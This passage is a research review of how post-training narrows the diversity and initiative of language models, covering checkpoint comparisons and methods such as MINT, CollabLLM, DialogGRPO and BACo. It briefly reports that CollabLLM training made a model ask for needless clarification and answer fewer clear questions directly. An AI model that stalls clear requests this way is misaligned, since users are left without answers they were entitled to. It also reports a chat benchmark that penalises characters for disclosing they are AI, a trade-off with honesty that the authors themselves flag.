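An early paper from Conjecture, *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) by the pseudonymous Janus, attributed these effects to RLHF. It compared OpenAI's base model davinci with its post-trained text-davinci-002. Asked for a random number from 0 to 100, the base model spread its probability fairly evenly, while text-davinci-002 strongly favored 97. Asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 nearly always answered that there was no single answer.

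Janus also changed words in the middle of that answer and let the model continue. The model usually adjusted to the change but still reached almost the same ending, that individuals must decide for themselves. Janus called such endings attractors.

The prompt's format also affected variation. According to *Mysteries of mode collapse*, text-davinci-002 gave much more evenly spread numbers when the prompt imitated a Python session. The same code helped far less inside a chat.

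Janus later learned that OpenAI hadn't used RLHF for text-davinci-002. OpenAI had instead fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples, which is a form of supervised training. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* corrected the claim, and the original post's title no longer includes the words "due to RLHF".

*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a reply from another researcher at Conjecture, tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. This model didn't settle on 97. The base model's answers weren't consistently more varied than those of the two post-trained models across four prompts for random numbers. The post suggests that the KL penalty in RLHF preserves variety by keeping the model close to its starting point, while ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty.

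A small KL distance at each turn can still allow a large change over a conversation, which weakens that argument. In the example of the three moves, the KL term is only about 0.33 nats per turn, yet ten advising turns in a row become nearly 300 times as likely. The mathematical limit the post relies on may be too loose to matter, by the post's own account.

A commenter raised a different objection, that uncertainty about the next token can stay high even when every sample ends the same way. *Mysteries of mode collapse* includes an anecdote about a model at OpenAI that researchers had accidentally trained too hard to produce positive text. Its stories ended in a wedding party whatever the prompt. The wording before that ending could have varied a great deal, so a per-token measure of uncertainty might not have shown that the stories all ended alike.

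Janus also tested whether post-training acts like a lower temperature, as it would if it only raised probabilities to a power such as γ. If so, raising the temperature should roughly restore the lost variety. At a temperature of 1.4 the answers about bugs barely changed, and at 1.9 they became nonsense before they became usefully different. Post-training must therefore change which responses are likely, as well as how concentrated the probability is on them.

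These posts relied on a handful of prompts and on models whose training OpenAI had described only in outline. They addressed the right question, but without a series of checkpoints they could not separate the effects of one training stage from those of the next.

### Matched checkpoints

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) compares the base and post-trained versions of Qwen 3 14B on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions. Each version answered every question ten times. Liu put two answers in the same cluster if they shared enough pairs of adjacent characters, so ten clusters means no two answers were alike. The base model averaged 9.26 clusters per question and the post-trained model 3.58. All ten answers fell into one cluster on 1% of questions for the base model and 28.5% for the post-trained model.

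This shows a clear effect of post-training, but the limit of 40 tokens per answer exaggerates it. When Liu raised the limit for the post-trained model on 50 of the questions, its average rose from 3.02 clusters at 40 tokens to 7.46 at 100 and 8.30 at 200. Even a base model that never repeated itself would be only 1.7 clusters ahead at 200 tokens. The post-trained model's answers may often begin the same way and then diverge.

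Comparing characters can also miss repetition when answers express the same idea in different words. When Liu clustered the post-trained model's answers to all 790 questions by meaning, 79% of questions had a single cluster, compared with 40% when clustering by characters. The 79% figure depends heavily on how similar two answers must be to count as the same. In a separate check on 50 questions, clustering with either of two embedding models showed a lot of repetition, but the two models' cluster counts for individual questions were almost uncorrelated (0.03). Clustering by meaning is therefore a poor guide to which questions get uniform answers.

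For other model families, developers have released checkpoints saved after each stage. The table shows how much of the base model's diversity remained in each checkpoint, measured in single responses. The Olmo and poem figures measure distance in meaning and the factual figures count clusters of characters, so changes along a row are more informative than differences between rows.

| Model and task | Source | After instruction tuning | After DPO | After RLVR |
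|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Think, 15 tasks | Karouzos and colleagues | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct, 15 tasks | Karouzos and colleagues | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| Tülu 3 70B, poems | Zhang and colleagues | 46% | 24% | – |
| Zephyr 7B, factual questions | Liu | 93% | 86% | – |
| Tülu 3 8B, factual questions | Liu | 95% | – | 98% |

Instruction tuning reduced diversity in all four cases where it started from the base model, and DPO reduced it further wherever researchers measured its effect separately. Both supervised training and preference optimisation can therefore narrow a model, although the early dispute treated them as competing explanations. In three of the four cases, the larger loss came during instruction tuning. In the Zephyr model, the two stages reduced diversity by almost the same amount.

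Liu nevertheless attributes the collapse mainly to DPO. The share of questions on which all ten Zephyr answers fell into one cluster was 0% for the base model, 1.5% after instruction tuning and 4% after DPO. With 200 questions, the increase after DPO is from three questions to eight, which is weak evidence. The average number of clusters fell by nearly the same amount at each stage, from 9.28 to 8.63 and then to 8.01.

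Uncertainty per token gives more support to Liu's conclusion. It fell from 1.175 nats to 1.055 after instruction tuning and to 0.776 after DPO. These values are equivalent to choosing among 3.2, 2.9 and 2.2 equally likely tokens. DPO had the larger effect on this measure, as expected from a method that sharpens probabilities.

The two Tülu results show how much the loss of diversity depends on the task. The 70-billion-parameter model lost about three-quarters of its diversity on poems by the end of DPO, while the 8-billion-parameter model ended close to its base version on factual questions. The task may not be the only reason, since the model sizes and the measures also differ. But poems leave far more room than factual questions for variety in meaning, and comparing characters would miss much of any loss in that variety.

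RLVR had small average effects, though it could sharply reduce diversity on a task it rewarded. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it lowered the Instruct model's diversity by 37% of the base model's level. A verifiable reward depends on the final answer, so it doesn't require a particular method, but Karouzos and colleagues think it concentrates probability on the most common correct method.

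The third Olmo route, RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning and kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average. Some of that diversity probably survived because the training changed the models much less in other ways too, so the result is only weak evidence that reinforcement learning is harmless when it comes first. The RL-Zero models solved 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. On stories, they kept almost all their variety, and a judge preferred them to the base model only half the time.

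Diversity also depended on the type of reward. The RL-Zero model rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity, and models rewarded for working code kept 88%.

If RL-Zero was trained without the KL penalty, as the final stage of the Think route was, it is also evidence against the idea that the penalty is what preserves variety. In that stage of Think, reinforcement learning slightly increased diversity. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that leaving out the penalty let the model recover responses that earlier stages had suppressed.

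There is much less stage-by-stage evidence on longer text and dialogue. In short stories, both instruction tuning and DPO made the text move more evenly between topics. In emotional-support conversations, instruction tuning hardly changed how often a small Llama model asked follow-up questions, while preference optimisation made it ask them less often. The stage that removes the most variety from single responses may therefore not be the one that most affects initiative.

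### Training recipes in dialogue

*Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a large study that compares different kinds of post-training in dialogue. It uses four models built on Llama 3.1 8B: Meta's instruction-tuned version, Tülu 3 after DPO, Tülu 3 after RLVR, and R1-Distill, which DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its R1 reasoning model.

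Each exchange began with a post from a forum for AI agents. One model replied to the post, and a second model then responded to both the post and the reply. The researchers ran all 16 pairings on the same 100,000 posts, for 1.6 million exchanges. They counted a response as hedging if its last paragraph contained any of 18 expressions such as "perhaps", "I think" or "not sure".

The table shows the share of second replies that contained hedging. Rows give the model that wrote the second reply, and columns give the model that wrote the first.

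| Second reply by | After Meta | After Tülu, DPO | After Tülu, RLVR | After R1-Distill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 40% | 34% | 35% | 40% |
| Tülu, DPO | 28% | 21% | 24% | 20% |
| Tülu, RLVR | 29% | 21% | 23% | 22% |
| R1-Distill | 20% | 16% | 16% | 34% |

Post-training recipes affect conversational style. Meta's version hedged in 34% to 40% of its replies and the Tülu models in 20% to 29%, although all share a base model. The Tülu rows before and after the final RLVR stage are almost identical, so that stage hardly affected hedging. It also had little average effect on diversity in single responses.

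R1-Distill's replies depended most on which model it was talking to. It hedged in 34% of replies to another R1-Distill model but only 16% of replies to either Tülu model. This 18-point difference was larger than any difference in hedging between models from different families in the study's controlled comparison. The difference was still about 15 points when the models were told to act as a thoughtful sceptic.

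Some of this may come from the way R1-Distill writes. It reasons before it concludes, and 93% of its full replies contained a hedge, compared with 22% of its last paragraphs. The researchers limited replies to 300 tokens. If the limit cut off a reply during the reasoning, its last paragraph would be reasoning rather than a conclusion. A partner's visible reasoning could also prompt more reasoning.

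The hedging detector is only moderately reliable. Its agreement with a model judge was fair on these exchanges (κ = 0.38) and much better on a set of models from four families (κ = 0.70). The detectors for disagreement and for correcting misunderstandings agreed with the judge hardly better than chance (κ = 0.03 each), so Zhang and colleagues base their main claim on hedging alone.

The study didn't include a base model, so it can't show whether any post-training recipe reduced variation. A high rate of hedging doesn't indicate variety either, since a model that began every reply with "perhaps" would score 1. Each exchange also ended after two replies, which came from different models unless a model was paired with itself, so the results don't show whether R1-Distill would keep adapting to its partner or settle into one level of hedging by the tenth turn.

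## Training models to vary and to take initiative

At least part of the flattening depends on how a model is post-trained. Several groups have changed what they reward or which examples they train on, and some of these changes made models repeat their moves less, ask more questions or adapt more to the other speaker. Most of the evidence comes from simulations, however. Of the five trained systems below, only CollabLLM has held conversations with real users in a published test.

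### Rewarding a change of tactic

After measuring how often assistants repeat their empathy tactics, Zhan and colleagues built a training method, MINT, that rewards a model for changing them:

1. The model reads a real emotional-support conversation up to the user's latest message and writes eight candidate replies.
2. The tactic classifiers label every sentence of each candidate. Each tactic's share of the labels gives a distribution Q, and the assistant's previous reply gives a second distribution P.
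3. A novelty score measures how far Q is from P. An optional breadth score measures how evenly Q covers the ten tactics.
4. A reward model trained on more than 36,000 comparisons between counselling replies scores each candidate's quality.
5. The researchers rescale each score to run from 0 to 1 within the group of eight, add the scores up, and reduce the total for replies over 200 tokens. Training then makes the candidates with above-average totals more probable. This kind of comparison within a group is called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation).

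The novelty score is the KL divergence, capped at 5, and the breadth score is the entropy:

D_KL(Q ‖ P) = Σ Q(k) log(Q(k)/P(k))

H(Q) = −Σ Q(k) log Q(k)

Suppose the previous reply consisted of two sentences of advice. Zhan and colleagues add 0.1 to every count so that no share is zero, which gives advice a share of 0.70 and every other tactic about 0.03. Three possible next replies would get these scores:

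| Candidate | Novelty | Breadth |
|---|---|---|
| Two sentences of advice | 0 | 1.27 |
| One sentence of advice and one question | 0.64 | 1.64 |
| Two questions | 2.03 | 1.27 |

The two scores favour different replies. Novelty favours dropping advice altogether, while breadth favours fitting more tactics into one reply.

The researchers trained two Qwen 3 models and tested them on 315 turns from human support conversations. A model judge rated empathy from 1 to 5. Stickiness, as before, is the probability that a tactic reappears in the next turn.

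| Method | Words per reply (4B) | Empathy (1.7B / 4B) | Stickiness (1.7B / 4B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 75 | 3.60 / 3.75 | 0.51 / 0.57 |
| Prompt listing tactics already used | 73 | 3.89 / 3.78 | 0.40 / 0.40 |
| Quality reward only | 205 | 4.42 / 4.62 | 0.65 / 0.67 |
| Quality and varied tokens | 149 | 4.38 / 4.58 | 0.63 / 0.57 |
| Quality and novelty | 170 | 4.54 / 4.67 | 0.51 / 0.42 |
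| Quality and breadth | 197 | 3.56 / 3.49 | 0.86 / 0.86 |
| All three | 183 | 4.25 / 4.08 | 0.64 / 0.72 |

The best version used quality and novelty without breadth. Compared with the plain prompt, it raised empathy by an average of 25.3% across the two models and cut stickiness by 26.3% in the 4B model, but it didn't reduce stickiness in the 1.7B model. Zhan and colleagues say it beat all the baselines on both measures, but telling the model which tactics it had already used gave lower stickiness at both sizes.

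The comparison between rewards is the most useful for finding causes, because the model, algorithm and quality reward stayed the same. Adding a reward for novelty lowered stickiness from 0.67 to 0.42 in the 4B model and from 0.65 to 0.51 in the smaller one, with no loss of empathy. Reinforcement learning therefore made the models more or less repetitive depending on the reward. Encouraging the model to spread its probability over more tokens helped much less, which suggests that varied wording doesn't by itself produce varied moves.

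Using fewer tactics also doesn't fully explain the improvement. After training, the 4B model used 4.67 of the ten tactics per reply, so its stickiness would be roughly 0.47 if it chose tactics independently each turn. The measured stickiness was 0.42, slightly below that chance level, whereas the untrained model's was about 0.10 above its own.

The main drawback was length. Replies more than doubled to 170 words, compared with 21 for the human supporters. The human replies scored only 2.90 for empathy, lower than any version of the models, so the judge's scores may partly depend on how long and explicit the expressions of support are. The 4B model's average rating for encouraging the user to elaborate rose from 1.64 to 4.86 out of 5, so nearly every reply must have invited the user to say more, which could become a new formula.

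No users took part, and because this was a static test, the models never had to vary a conversation that already contained their own replies.

### Scoring a reply by what follows

MINT looks back one turn, but its reward still covers a single reply. So does the reward in ordinary DPO with multi-turn conversations, which Graf and colleagues used to improve late answers. *COLLABLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) instead scores a reply by the conversation it leads to.

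Their method gives a simulated user a hidden goal, such as an article to write. After the model's reply m, the simulated user and the model continue for a few turns, and the researchers score the result. They do this for several possible futures and take the average:

reward(m) = E[R(conversation so far + m + simulated future)]

The reward R is a score for the finished task plus a model judge's rating of how interactive the conversation was, minus a penalty for length. The researchers use these rewards to select examples for instruction tuning, to build preference pairs for DPO, or to train the model while it talks to the simulated user.

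One of their examples shows why a reply's effect on later turns matters. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into tokens. Reply A gives code that also removes punctuation and common words, which the user didn't want. Reply B asks which tokeniser to use and how to handle errors. A judge of immediate helpfulness prefers A because it looks more complete. An immediate test of the code gives both replies zero, since A is wrong and B contains no code. After two or three simulated turns, B scores much higher because the user's answers to its questions lead to working code.

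Wu and colleagues also trained versions of the model on immediate rewards, including one that used the same task, interactivity and length components as the look-ahead reward. On document writing, the look-ahead reward led to better documents, shorter conversations and higher interactivity than immediate rewards did. This comparison is close to a direct test of whether rewarding single replies makes assistants passive, and it suggests that such rewards contribute. But the researchers didn't measure how much the model's turns varied.

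In simulated document writing, training raised Llama 3.1 8B's interactivity score from 46 to 92. Prompting the untuned model to ask follow-up questions raised it only to 62. Some of the gain from training is unsurprising because the reward included interactivity. Training also raised accuracy on maths problems from 11.0% to 16.5%.

The user study is stronger evidence. Wu and colleagues paid 201 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement over at least eight turns with one of three anonymous assistants: an untuned model, a prompted model or a trained model. Compared with the untuned model, the trained model increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%. Participants rated the interaction every three turns. Ratings of the untuned model fell between turns 6 and 9, while ratings of the other two rose over the conversation.

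Participants' comments fit the idea of a flat conversation. One user of the untuned model wrote, "The AI just agreed with me on pretty much everything." A user of the prompted version complained that it kept asking the same questions, so a model can take more initiative and still be repetitive. One participant who used the trained model also had to repeat information.

Training also made the model ask for clarification when it didn't need to. On a separate set of questions about short texts, it asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16.3%. But it answered only 72.3% of the clear questions directly, down from 90.4%.

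The study can't show whether training restored something that post-training had removed. Wu and colleagues call the untuned Llama a pretrained base model, but participants praised it for following instructions, which suggests it may have been the instruction-tuned version. Either way, the study didn't compare a base model with the post-trained version of the same model.

### Learning when to ask

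Simulating users throughout training takes a lot of compute. DialogGRPO, the method Zhang and colleagues developed alongside VagueBench, does all the simulation before training and stores the results in a map of possible dialogues.

Each point on the map is a set of facts that the assistant has learned. For "Help me work on this article", the first point might contain only the request. A later point might add that the user wants a summary, and a third that the summary should have five bullet points. At each point, a strong model with access to the missing facts proposes several questions, and a simulated user answers them. Two sequences of questions that reveal the same facts lead to the same point, which keeps the map small.

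Each question then receives a reward with two parts. The first counts the new facts it reveals, up to a limit. The second estimates its longer-term value by following several paths from that point to the end of the dialogue and averaging

F1 − λL

Here F1 measures how well the final answer covers the user's wishes without adding unsupported assumptions, L is the number of questions on the path, and λ is the penalty per question. A question can therefore earn credit for making later questions more useful.

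Zhang and colleagues calculate each question's advantage, A, by subtracting the average reward at that point from the question's reward and dividing by the standard deviation. In training, they weight each question by exp(A/β). Suppose three questions have rewards of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2. Their advantages are 1.22, 0 and −1.22, so with β = 1 their weights are about 3.4, 1 and 0.3. The model therefore learns mainly from the best question. This stage of training doesn't need a simulated user.

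Most of DialogGRPO's gain on VagueBench didn't require reinforcement learning. After ordinary instruction tuning on the best paths through the map, Qwen 3.5 27B asked questions on 85.6% of fully vague requests and 6.4% of complete ones, close to DialogGRPO's 91.2% and 5.2%. Instruction tuning can therefore teach a model either to ask questions or to answer immediately, depending on the demonstrations.

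The long-term part of the reward mainly improved the final answers. Without it, F1 on fully vague requests fell from 0.67 to 0.60, while the number of facts the model learned per question hardly changed.

The habit transferred less well to other material. On AmbigQA, a set of factual questions that includes ambiguous ones, the trained Qwen model asked for clarification on 16.3% of the ambiguous questions, up from 1.1%. A Gemma model trained the same way did so on 34.4%. After training, scores on six tests of general ability were about the same or slightly higher.

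The larger uncertainty is how real people would respond. The simulated user always cooperates and has fixed wishes, but a real user might give half an answer, change their mind or refuse to answer a fifth question. Zhang and colleagues accept that their results are probably an upper bound. DialogGRPO also rewards only questions about missing information, so it doesn't teach a model to open a new topic.

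### Shortening repeated references

Unlike people, GPT-5 hardly shortened its repeated descriptions in the experiment by Jones and colleagues. In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) trained two models to shorten repeated references.

The researchers used a program to find repeated references to the same thing in 2,000 television scripts, then built about 21,000 preference pairs of two kinds. For later mentions, the preferred line used the script's shorter phrase and the rejected line repeated the longer first mention. For first mentions, the longer phrase was preferred, because a listener wouldn't yet know what a phrase like "the blue one" referred to.

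The researchers also taught the models to write a special marker before each repeated reference. They then used a variant of DPO, because ordinary DPO can make both the preferred and the rejected line less probable when the two differ by only a few words.

To test the models on a different task, Hua and colleagues had them play a guessing game. Each model saw the names of four everyday objects and described one without using its name, and GPT-4o mini guessed which object it was. Each object came up six times.

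| Speaker | Characters in round 1 | Characters in round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, trained | 42.1 | 31.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 48.4 | 41.6 |
| People | – | 17.3 |

The trained models shortened their descriptions by 26% and 14% and introduced fewer new words each time, while untrained models often made their descriptions longer. The conversation changes between early and late turns as the speakers come to share a vocabulary, as people do. By one measure of flatness, this is a loss of variation because the model repeats more of its own wording. A reward for varied wording alone could therefore discourage it.

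The training did little harm to performance. The trained models' descriptions led to slightly fewer correct guesses in the first round, but accuracy improved during the game and ended close to the original models' level. On a broad test of ability, Gemma's score rose by 0.2 points and Llama's fell by 0.8. In a second test, where the models answered questions using documents, a model judge more often found the trained models' references shorter than the originals'.

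Human speakers provided the baseline but never talked to the trained models. The baseline leaves out the 35.5% of participants who kept changing their descriptions, because Hua and colleagues believe these participants misunderstood the instructions. That is plausible, but excluding them makes people look more consistent than the full group was.

### A human-like chat system

Most assistants must reply exactly once to every message. *Toward Anthropomorphic Dialogue* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction in AnthroDial, a system for private chats in Chinese. The model plays a character with a personality, a relationship to the other speaker and a memory of earlier chats. At each step it drafts a message, sets a delay before sending it, and chooses whether to stay silent. If the other speaker writes during the delay, the model can revise the draft. It can therefore send two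 messages in a row, wait, or let a conversation end.

The researchers fine-tuned two Qwen models on 16,436 of these decisions, taken from simulated chats that had passed a strict filter. They then applied GRPO with a reward that is based on ten aspects of conversation and gives extra weight to the model's weaker skills.

Three of the ten aspects are especially relevant to flatness. Rhythm covers how the model divides and times its messages. Context covers whether the model remembers facts, keeps track of changes and avoids repeated questions. Initiative covers follow-up questions, sharing something personal, changing the subject and proposing actions. A model judge scored each aspect from 0 to 1 in up to 100 simulated chats per model.

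| Model and training | Rhythm | Context | Initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, original | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.89 |
| 9B, instruction tuning | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| 9B, then reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 27B, original | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 27B, instruction tuning | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 27B, then reinforcement learning | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Instruction tuning produced most of the smaller model's gains. In the larger model, reinforcement learning improved rhythm and context but lowered the share of chats that met every criterion for initiative from 97% to 88%. This may be because the model already scored so highly on initiative that the reward gave initiative little extra weight, but Song and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

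The 27B model met every criterion on all ten aspects in 39% of chats, compared with 32% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best model without this training. The comparison isn't fair, because Song and colleagues used the benchmark's own scenarios and judge in the 27B model's reinforcement learning, and the other models had no such training. The researchers used no human raters, and a fixed model played the other speaker in every chat.

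The benchmark also creates a trade-off with honesty, because a chat scores zero if the character mentions being an AI. Song and colleagues say that a real product should disclose that the character is an AI, which would mean disclosing it outside the character's messages or changing the rule.

### Mixing in the base model

Other methods use the base model while the assistant writes, without changing the assistant's weights. In the tandem models of Kang and colleagues, the base model produces whole candidate replies and the post-trained model chooses among them. BACo, the method Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, switches between the two models within a reply.

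In the best version, the base model writes the next token when its most probable token has a probability below a threshold γ, unless the post-trained model's most probable token is punctuation or formatting. The post-trained model writes all other tokens. If a user asks where to spend the summer, the base model might spread its probability over many destinations, so it would write the start of the name. After "Grand", it might give "Canyon" a probability close to 1, so the post-trained model would write the next token. Raising γ makes the base model write more of the text.

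Wang and colleagues compare methods by plotting diversity against quality at different settings and measuring the area under the curve. On the two-turn MT-Bench, BACo scored 0.681 and the post-trained model alone scored 0.320. Four expert annotators also compared sets of replies to prompts from WildChat. They found BACo's replies more varied 63.9% of the time and rated their quality at 3.83 out of 5, compared with 3.44 for the post-trained model. The difference was larger for format than for content. The annotators' agreement about diversity was only fair (κ = 0.27), and they judged finished replies without taking part in the conversations.

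These results suggest that a model doesn't have to give up quality for variety, at least in the settings tested. The base model was essential, since combining two post-trained models gave almost no benefit. The switching rule mattered less. On a set of open-ended prompts, random switching scored 0.451 on average and the best rule scored 0.474, although random switching did worse on measures of meaning.

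BACo requires running two models at once, and replies can stop too early when γ is high. It also uses the base model less as a reply goes on, so it might vary an assistant's openings more than its closing offers, but Wang and colleagues didn't measure openings and closings separately.

Conformative decoding, which Peeperkorn and colleagues present in *Mind the Gap* (a different paper from the one of that name on politeness), combines the two models' probabilities at every token. It first keeps only the post-trained model's most probable tokens, up to a total of 95%, then gives each one the score

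γ log p_post-trained + (1 − γ) log p_base

Suppose the post-trained model gives probabilities of 0.80, 0.16 and 0.04 to starting a reply with "Try", "What" and "Ha", while the base model gives 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30. The post-trained probabilities of "Try" and "What" add up to 0.96, so the method discards "Ha". Between the two remaining tokens, the base model raises the probability of "What" from 0.17 to 0.34 when γ = 0.5. If the post-trained model had instead given "Try" a probability of 0.97, the method would have discarded every other token, and the base model would have had no effect.

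This limit protects quality but also restricts how much variety the method can restore. Peeperkorn and colleagues tested it on stories for 53 writing prompts and found modest gains in diversity, with no clear loss of quality by automatic measures. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, whose stories for the same prompt became no more diverse and whose wording became less varied. The researchers say that a higher γ would increase diversity, but in their formula γ is the weight on the post-trained model, which implies that a higher γ would reduce it. They used a γ of 0.5, which gives the two models equal weight under either reading.

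The experiment included no dialogue and no human raters. Both methods measure variety among separate attempts at the same prompt, which corresponds to next-turn diversity. Neither group tested whether an assistant that uses the base model this way would also vary its turns within a long conversation, or whether the base model's occasional mistakes would accumulate there.
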